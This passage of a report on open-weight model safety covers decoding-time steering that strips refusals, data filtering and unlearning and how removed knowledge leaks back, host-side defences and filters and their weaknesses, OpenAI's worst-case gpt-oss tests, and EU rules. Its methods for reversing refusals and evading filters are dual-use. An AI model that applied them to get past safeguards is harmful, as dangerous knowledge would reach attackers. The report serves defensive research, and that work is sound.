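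In principle, a developer could use the same approach for reward-guided decoding, by guessing the attacker's reward and guidance strength and training the model to stay safe under them. But the attacker chooses both after the developer releases the weights, so if the developer trained for a guidance strength of 2, the attacker can set it to 4.

### Can a preference resist in principle?

Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of decoding procedures, the best model for a known procedure is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled. Training that accounts for the decoder changes only the reward $R$, so decoding with $-R$ at the same $\beta$ would restore the reference model. In the worst-of-N experiment, $R$ spans slightly less than 1 point and the researchers used values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.09. The ideal trained model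 would therefore suppress the worst answer, relative to the best, by at most an extra 11 to 100 nats, depending on $\beta$. An exactly opposite reward would cancel even 100 nats of suppression, which sampling alone could not overcome.

A refusal that is only a preference can't withstand an attacker whose reward expresses exactly the opposite preference. Real attackers' rewards are less accurate, and stronger refusal training forces attackers to amplify the errors. Suppose an attacker's reward favours harmful tokens over refusals by 2 points on average, but is typically off by 0.5 points on any one token. Overcoming a suppression of 4 nats takes a guidance strength of 2, which doubles the errors to 1 nat, enough to make a token 2.7 times too likely or too unlikely. If the developer triples the suppression to 12 nats, the attacker needs a guidance strength of 6, and the errors grow to 3 nats,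 or a factor of 20. Text generated with errors of that size at every token would probably be useless.

Deep and strong suppression could therefore defend a model by ruining the steered text, even though it can't make steering impossible. This defence works best against a reward learned separately from the model. An attacker who instead uses the log-ratio between the base and aligned models doesn't have to raise the guidance strength, because the log-ratio grows with the suppression. But this kind of token-by-token reversal did worst on Zhou and colleagues' most strongly trained models, so the attacker's mathematical advantage may be hard to use in practice.

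A more durable defence would have to change what the model can write as well as what it tends to write. Circuit breakers are designed to do this in a model that has already learned the dangerous material, data filtering to keep the material out, and unlearning to remove it.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Recovery training and tamper-resistant training might prevent accidents and discourage casual users, but they don't delay a determined attacker for long. Developers may argue that a defence only has to make misuse more trouble than it is worth. Recovery training does this for people who rely on repeated sampling, and some tamper-resistant methods stop weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a tuned defence called Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning,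 every version of the two defences they tuned in this way scored at least 0.82.

Casper and colleagues add that defences tend to look stronger in the papers that introduce them than in tests by other researchers. The original papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while in other researchers' tests the best methods withstood several hundred training steps. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes of computation and tens of dollars to overcome its defences. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but it isn't clear how big.

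An attacker can also use the cheapest method that works. Training an open-weight model to resist steering adds little protection as long as fine-tuning an adapter for gpt-oss-120b costs about $9. If fine-tuning became expensive, the extra cost of steering would start to matter, especially since every user has to pay it.

The argument that training makes attacks harder is stronger for hosted models whose providers reveal token probabilities but keep the weights private. Customers can't edit those models, so if training makes steering less reliable, their only easy alternative is prompting.

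## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model help?

A model that has learned to refuse a question may still contain the information needed to answer it, which is why steering can bring the answer out. Developers can instead try to release a model without that information, either by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by removing what the model learned from it.

### What a reward can't supply

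Steering can't add knowledge that a model lacks. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices with four plausible options each, and nothing in the model indicates which options are right. Only one of the $4^{10}$ combinations, about one in a million, is correct. A reward for compliance scores them all equally because each looks like a helpful answer, so the model stops refusing but its answer is only a guess.

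A reward model that recognises the right options could single out the correct combination at a KL divergence of $\ln 4^{10}$, or 13.9 nats, even if the language model had no knowledge of the procedure. A helper model that has learned the procedure could do the same. But a person with such a helper can also ask it directly, so steering a larger model that lacks that knowledge adds only what the larger model does better, such as planning or clear writing.

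### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filters kept all training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. The strictest filter discarded the rest, while a milder one used a small classifier to restore harmless documents for the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

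Each model then trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second version, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

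O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, but had no effect on the filtered models because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

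This resistance costs little to overcome by fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50. Suitable text may cost far more, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

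Maiwald and colleagues found in their own experiments that filtering can be undone cheaply when the missing data is easy to get. They trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and left all viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at others, and the gap grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, closed the gap for at most about $80.

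Filters can also act on single tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They replaced medical words and phrases with a placeholder and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

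### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

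Halving the number of documents that contain a fact is very different from removing them all, because a fact that appeared in 200 documents would still appear in about 100. The comparison is also between two separately developed models, so other differences could have hidden a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues' design provides better evidence because their models differ only in the data. The gpt-oss result therefore doesn't show that filtering is ineffective, but it shows that a developer can truthfully report filtering the data without having made the model noticeably more ignorant. Casper and colleagues add that published model descriptions often leave out how much data the developer removed, which makes such claims hard to compare.

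Filtering dangerous knowledge out of one model also achieves less when other models already contain it. On most of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

### Facts from the prompt and from reasoning

A user can put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

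O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker when a model can search, compare dozens of papers and apply them to a particular problem. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk tests. If a model can browse, steering could remove its refusals while the documents supply the facts.

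Models can also infer some of what a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well protein models predict the effects of mutations. In unfiltered models, predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale from the smallest model to the largest. In models trained without viral proteins, they improved by 0.071, 36% as much, presumably because the models applied what they had learned from other organisms. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. More capable models seem more likely to infer the missing information, although in the experiments so far, all on small models, filtering became more effective as model size increased.

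### Why filtering doesn't remove dispositions

There is little good evidence that filtering training data makes a model polite or keeps it from ever helping with crime. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent advantage under fine-tuning.

Filtering training data may work better against dangerous knowledge than against the tendency to comply with harmful requests, because models learn the two differently. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily produce it. Complying with a request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from any text in which someone answers a question. No filter could remove that tendency without removing most of what makes the model useful. Some experiments have even found that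 models trained on less toxic text are less resistant to certain attacks, perhaps because a model needs to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models in the same way to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused both kinds almost equally often. Steering could presumably undo such refusals, but the model's answers would be poor.

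### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, which takes much less compute than training a new one. Some methods use gradient ascent on the unwanted text. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on that text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text close to what they were. The knowledge usually comes back after a little fine-tuning.

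A model can behave as though it lacks some knowledge and still relearn it quickly, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's token probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept much of its knowledge of Korean, although its outputs no longer showed it.

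A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues propose distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, as a second step after unlearning. The new model learns what the unlearned model still does, without inheriting the weights that hold the suppressed knowledge.

Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it:

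$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the original weights is kept. Greater damage takes more computation to repair but makes relearning slower. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. This result came from small models and artificial tasks, though the method also helped on WMDP.

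The bilingual model's output probabilities nearly matched those of a model that had never learned Korean. Steering should therefore recover little Korean from either, even though fine-tuning recovers it quickly from the bilingual model. However, an average divergence close to zero can hide rare tokens that a strong reward would amplify. Distillation wouldn't necessarily help with those, because the new model learns from the old one's probabilities and may copy the rare tokens too.

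### What legitimate users lose

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter discarded any document with two suspicious terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training, many of them harmless. A model trained this way may be less useful to someone studying infectious disease, even if its average score on general tests stays the same.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this side effect with medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as its closest neighbour. They removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text, to make the model worse at predicting it. The table compares this with other methods on a model of about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse the model became at predicting correct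 answers, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text it took for the model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Added loss, general subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
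| Removing documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training made recovery about 20 times slower than removing documents alone did, with a fairly small extra loss in biology. Its advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. But undoing it took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. Undoing ordinary filtering took 0.10 million tokens, which would fit in one long novel. That little text can hardly teach a model medicine, so some of the recovery probably came from learning the style of medical papers. These figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how long real expertise would take to relearn.

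Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that the effects of filtering last when it covers whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets niche topics. The most effective filters therefore also remove the most knowledge useful to legitimate users, whereas developers would like to remove only the few facts that matter for weapons. This conflict is worse in computer security, because defenders need to know how attacks work.

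### Getting unlearned facts out by decoding

Most tests of unlearning let the model give only its likeliest answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew many answers at random and scored the best one:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

$S_j$ measures how well answer $j$ matches the fact the model was supposed to forget. In one experiment, a small Llama model learned facts about invented authors and was then made to unlearn some of them. The table shows how often at least one answer contained the right fact.

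| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on these facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| After Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The third row shows that most of the rise for unlearned models, which Reisizadeh and colleagues describe as leakage, is luck. A model that had never seen the facts got 62.2% right at least once in 128 tries. In a test on news articles, a model trained without the relevant story produced the correct number of a new bus route, 669, which was replacing route 666. The measure also uses the correct answer to pick the best of the 128 tries, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do unless a reward model can recognise it.

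The model in the last row may be vulnerable to steering, even though its result looks like a great success. It gives the right answer far less often than a model that lacks the knowledge would, so it has learned to avoid that answer. A suitable reward could reverse this preference.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found a different leak, which affects even models retrained without the unwanted data. If the developer has already released a version that includes it, a user can compare the two:

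$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

This is the same log-ratio arithmetic that steers a model with two helpers. Setting $w=1$ reproduces the earlier model, and a larger $w$ exaggerates what the removed data contributed. The researchers gave Phi-1.5, a small model, the first half of passages from a WMDP dataset. The retrained version completed 1.1% of them almost word for word and the earlier version 7.9%, while the combination completed 21.8%. With Llama 2 7B, the gain over the earlier version was much smaller, from 6.2% to 8.7%.

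All the recovered knowledge came from the earlier version, which the user already had. The new release helped the user by revealing what the developer had removed. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, removing knowledge is much more useful before the first release than after it.

Some unlearning methods aren't suited to open models. *UCD* (2025) presents unlearning by contrastive decoding, which changes only the logits and leaves the model itself unchanged. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes a related method that trains an assistant model to memorise the unwanted data and then subtracts its logits from the main model's. A user who runs the model can skip the subtraction. If the developer has also released the assistant, the user could add its logits instead.

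### Does missing information guarantee resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject doesn't necessarily take a long time to learn it. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another.

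Their simplest example is a model that should output its input $X$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes $aX$, where $a$ is its only weight. With $a=0$, the output is always zero and contains no information about the right answer. But the model's structure allows one training step of the right size to set $a$ to 1, after which the model is always correct.

Large models have a related weakness. Their attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys, and only the products affect the output. Multiplying all the query weights by 10 and dividing all the key weights by 10 therefore leaves every output unchanged. But under plain gradient descent, the key weights then effectively learn 100 times as fast and the query weights 100 times as slowly. As a result, two models with identical behaviour and information can take very different times to fine-tune.

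Rosati and colleagues tried this on O'Brien and colleagues' models, fine-tuning each for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

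They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is considered, but their results support a weaker claim. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, which a model can memorise, but the filtered model remained 6 points behind on new questions. The comparison also sped up recovery only in the filtered model, while an attacker could look for the fastest version of either. The runs were short, and some of the accuracy may come from guessable questions, like those O'Brien and colleagues removed from their own test. The experiment does show that slow recovery in one test does not guarantee resistance to an attacker who prepares the weights first.

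None of this makes a filtered model easier to steer. Rescaling leaves every output probability unchanged, so reward-guided decoding selects from the same continuations as before. Rosati and colleagues say that their results don't affect limits on what a model reveals while it runs. A filtered model could take little compute to fine-tune and still give only guesses to a user who steers it without fine-tuning.

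That prediction is untested, because none of these filtering studies used reward-guided decoding. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching models with and without filtering, so researchers could steer both with the same reward and count the correct answers. If the reward contained no biology, the filtered model should comply as often as the unfiltered one but give far fewer correct answers. Repeating the test with a helper model trained on the subject would show how much of the missing knowledge a helper can restore.

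## What can developers and hosting companies do outside the model?

Data filtering and safety training change the weights before anyone runs the model. Developers can also try to control how the model runs, or withhold all or part of a release. Rules about decoding work only if the company that sets them also runs the model.

Only the user can enforce such rules on their own machine. A developer can publish a recommended decoding program alongside the weights, but a user can replace it as easily as leave out a filter. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) therefore assumes that a developer cannot control how local users configure their software.

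A company that hosts the same open-weight model on its own servers has far more control. It chooses the decoding method, decides what to return besides text, and can check each answer before sending it. But its rules apply only to its customers. Someone it turns away can try a more lenient host, download the weights, or rent processors from a cloud company that has no part in the decoding. Hosts matter most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people have the hardware to run.

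### What a host can keep back

A customer can steer a hosted model directly only if they can see or change the probabilities of candidate tokens. Some hosts return the few most likely tokens with their probabilities, and some let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. A host can remove both features. Even a short list of probabilities allows some steering, as Qian and colleagues showed with GPT-4o. A host can also refuse to continue an answer that the customer has begun, which blocks attacks that supply the first few words of a harmful reply. These limits also inconvenience honest customers, such as developers who use token probabilities to judge how confident a model is in an answer.

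Hiding the probabilities is only a partial defence, because Wang and colleagues report steering models with access to text alone. Zhang and colleagues report that grammar constraints, which are commonly used to keep generated code valid, can also bypass a model's refusals. A host could accept only constraints that it has tested. Screening finished answers is a more general remedy, since the filter works the same way however the software chose the tokens.

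### Steering towards refusal

A host can also use steering to make a model's outputs safer, which was its original purpose. SafeDecoding (2024) relies on the observation that words of warning often keep a high probability even when a jailbreak has made a harmful answer likely. It trains a second, more cautious version of the model and boosts the tokens that are more probable in that version than in the original.

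Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, combine two steps. They first nudge the model's activations towards those produced by examples of safe answers. Then they use a helper model fine-tuned on about 100 harmful answers as a guide to what to avoid. If $p(v)$ is the main model's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the helper's, the new score is

$$s(v) = p(v) - \lambda\,\frac{\max(p(v),\,q(v))}{\sum_u \max(p(u),\,q(u))}$$

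Suppose the main model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, while the harmful helper gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, the value Banerjee and colleagues used, "Sorry" scores 0.20 and "Sure" scores −0.19. Scores drop most for tokens that are more probable under the helper than under the main model.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The first three rows give the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful, and the last row covers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

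| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeDecoding | SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests | 20.0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions | 49.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| AdvBench, prompts rewritten by an attacking model | 52% | 10% | 2% |
| Harmless questions refused | 17.8% | 80.3% | 20.1% |

The differences between the columns are more believable than the rates. Qi and colleagues found that this model opened almost all its answers to the same instructions with a stock refusal phrase, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful rate of 49%. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each response raised ethical concerns, a question broad enough that some refusals could be counted as harmful. Their description of how they counted refusals of harmless questions is also confused. Still, an increase in these refusals from 18% to 80% would be a serious problem for a host, because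 many paying customers have good reasons to ask about medicines, historical weapons or computer security.

SafeInfer worked less well on Mistral 7B, a model with weaker safety training. It reduced the rate of harmful responses from 65% to 21.5% on AdvBench, and from 72% to 48% on a set of questions about technology.

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs one model twice for each token instead of using a second model. The first run includes a learned instruction to be safe, the second a learned instruction to comply with anything, and the method subtracts a multiple of the second set of logits from the first. Learning the two instructions takes less than three minutes per model, but running the model twice roughly doubles the computation for every answer. Averaged over seven models, the share of safe responses to one set of harmful questions rose from 61%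 to 96%. On AdvBench, the share rose from 29% to 67% for Bloom 7B, the least safe of the seven, and stayed at 99% for Vicuna 13B.

Another approach adjusts the input rather than the decoding. A language model reads each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) generates an answer, scores it for harm with OpenAI's moderation tool, and tries small random changes to the embeddings to find a direction that lowers the score. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.1, usually after one or two steps. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

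On 2,000 harmful prompts written to get around refusals, the moderation tool flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 165 of Qwen3 14B's and 17 of gpt-oss-20b's before the adjustment, and none after it. For the small Gemma 3 1B, the number fell from 278 to 59, and Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that their method adds to a model's safety training but can't fully replace it. The zeros are partly a result of how the method works, because it keeps going until the tool that does the final scoring no longer flags the answer. An independent judge might have found some harmful answers left. Adjusting a prompt took between 12 and 28 seconds on average, though most prompts needed no adjustment.

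Unlike decoding arithmetic, this method may not work equally well in both directions. When Saglam and Kalogerias reversed it to look for more harmful answers, they found nothing meaningfully harmful. They suggest that small changes to a refusing model's input mostly lead to another refusal.

In the published results for these methods, attackers controlled only the prompt. That is a fair test for a host that returns only text, but it doesn't show what would happen if customers could also see or change token probabilities.

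### Checks on the generated text

Two simpler safeguards did little to stop steering with Qian and colleagues' recovered reward on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. A perplexity filter rejects answers that are too improbable, but many steered answers were fluent enough to pass at moderate thresholds. A top-k restriction, which allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, stopped the steering only when $k$ was small enough to damage the variety of the model's text.

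Perplexity filters have trouble with efficient steering for a mathematical reason. If steered text is as varied as ordinary text, a KL divergence of $D$ nats over an answer of $T$ tokens changes the perplexity, as measured by the original model, to roughly

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{steered}} \approx \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ordinary}} \cdot e^{D/T}$$

If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, making it answer half the time takes about 2.8 nats of KL divergence. Over 200 tokens, that raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, far less than the normal variation between answers. The filter therefore catches clumsy steering, such as the helper-model attacks that produced near-gibberish from Llama 3.1 8B, but misses steering concentrated on a few important words.

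Neither safeguard restricts a user who runs the model themselves, because both are part of the decoding software, which the user controls. A host can enforce both, but a customer who receives only text can't directly apply a reward to individual tokens anyway. The top-k limit matters more when a host reveals token probabilities, because it then determines how many candidate tokens the customer sees.

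### Holding back part of a release

Developers have more control before a release than after it. They could, for example, publish the aligned model without its base version. Zhou and colleagues' reversal method needs the token probabilities of both models, so an attacker who has only the aligned one can't compute the log-ratio between them. A developer could also host the base model and return only text, which would let people study its answers without giving them exact probabilities.

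Withholding a large model's base version blocks only some attacks. Attacks that use the contrast between two small helper models don't need it, and Qian and colleagues recovered a usable reward from the difference between two aligned models. Withholding it also hurts research such as that of Qi and colleagues, who discovered how shallow refusal training is by comparing aligned models with their base versions.

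A developer can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe a range of options between closed and open, beginning with trials for a small group. The developer might then let outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers, and would have reason not to block harmful training data, since the purpose is to see how people would misuse the model. The developer could also test steering at this stage by giving selected testers full token probabilities while it can still withdraw the model.

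In a split deployment, the user's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the others. If the server keeps the final layers, it computes the logits and can choose the tokens itself. But the two machines have to communicate for every token, which makes the model slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small. Running a model on encrypted inputs currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Casper and colleagues see these techniques as possible steps toward an open release, but none of them limits what a user can do once the weights are public.

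### Testing the worst version

Because users can modify an open-weight model, testing the released version does little to measure the risk. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI accepted this argument and had its own researchers play the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

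They first trained gpt-oss-120b with a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they added specialist data and practice with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

The released model scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it refused them all. After the training, it outscored human experts on those questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the company's "High" risk level. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. The training made little difference in cybersecurity, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated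 network without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

Wallace and colleagues didn't test reward-guided decoding, but their results indirectly cover most of what it could do. Their modified model hardly ever refused and had extra training in the dangerous subjects, so a reward that only removes refusals shouldn't make the released model more capable than theirs. This argument doesn't cover a helper model with knowledge of its own, and they list combining gpt-oss with other models among the methods they left out. They did try letting the model choose the best of several next steps, which improved its hacking scores only slightly. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level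 hacking puzzles. An attacker might manage that many attempts offline but could hardly hide them on a live system.

A developer needs a separate test of steering if it relies on refusals surviving modification, but has little need for one if it assumes, as OpenAI did, that attackers will remove all refusals.

The study has other limits. The specialist training data was fairly small, and Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. The conclusion also applies only to one model from August 2025. OpenAI had begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a month earlier. Open-weight models have since become more capable, so developers can't assume that newer releases would pass the same test.

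Few developers have followed the example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced models openly in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders can test a model after its release, as they did with Kimi K2.5, but their results come too late to inform the developer's decision to release it.

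### What the law requires

European Union law comes closest to requiring tests of this kind. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. A recall of an open-weight model could at most stop further distribution.

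The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most advanced systems. Some openly licensed models are exempt from part of the rules, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes clear that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights of such a model therefore doesn't free its developer from the safety duties.

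The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse them with model evaluations and other evidence, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and assess the model again. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission notes, but companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way.

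The Code's preamble also says that assessments should consider foreseeable software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work. Modified decoding software seems to fit that description. A developer who tested an open-weight model only as released, with ordinary decoding, would struggle to argue that it had followed this principle. The Code's examples of safety measures include phased access that starts with registered users of a hosted service, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

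In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues surveyed national rules elsewhere and found them much weaker. In the United States, President Trump had rescinded an order that required developers of advanced AI to report to the government, and the remaining federal guidelines on managing AI risk were voluntary. China's rules for generative AI services covered open and closed models but focused on matters such as content control and intellectual property. The United Kingdom tested advanced models through its AI Security Institute but had no rules specific to open weights.

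### The arguments for openness and restriction

Supporters of openness point out that people can do things with open weights that they can't do through a hosted service, such as examining how a model works, adapting it to a local language or a specialist job, and continuing to use it after its maker stops supporting it. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with spreading research and power beyond a few companies, and cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1 as an example. Most of what researchers know about removing refusals, and about preventing their removal, comes from open-weight models.

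The economic evidence is less direct. Özcan and colleagues cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, but the estimates they give for the effect on national income concern open science and open-source software in general. Supporters can also point out that when similar models are already public, withholding another deprives honest users of it and does little to hinder criminals.

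The case for restricting open-weight releases is that they are permanent and that people who never agreed to them bear some of the risk. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that waiting for it would be a mistake. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

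Advocates of restriction also answer the point about similar models by arguing that small increases add up. If each new release scores three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best model already available, ten releases raise the top score by thirty points. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on such comparisons, warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

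What a model can do without refusals matters more to this dispute than whether users can steer it. Refusal training is a poor reason to release a model with dangerous abilities, and a model whose abilities are harmless enough need not be kept private just because users can steer it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access along these lines, with open weights only where credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable. Developers would have to agree on what counts as evidence, and they had no common standard at the time of the proposal.
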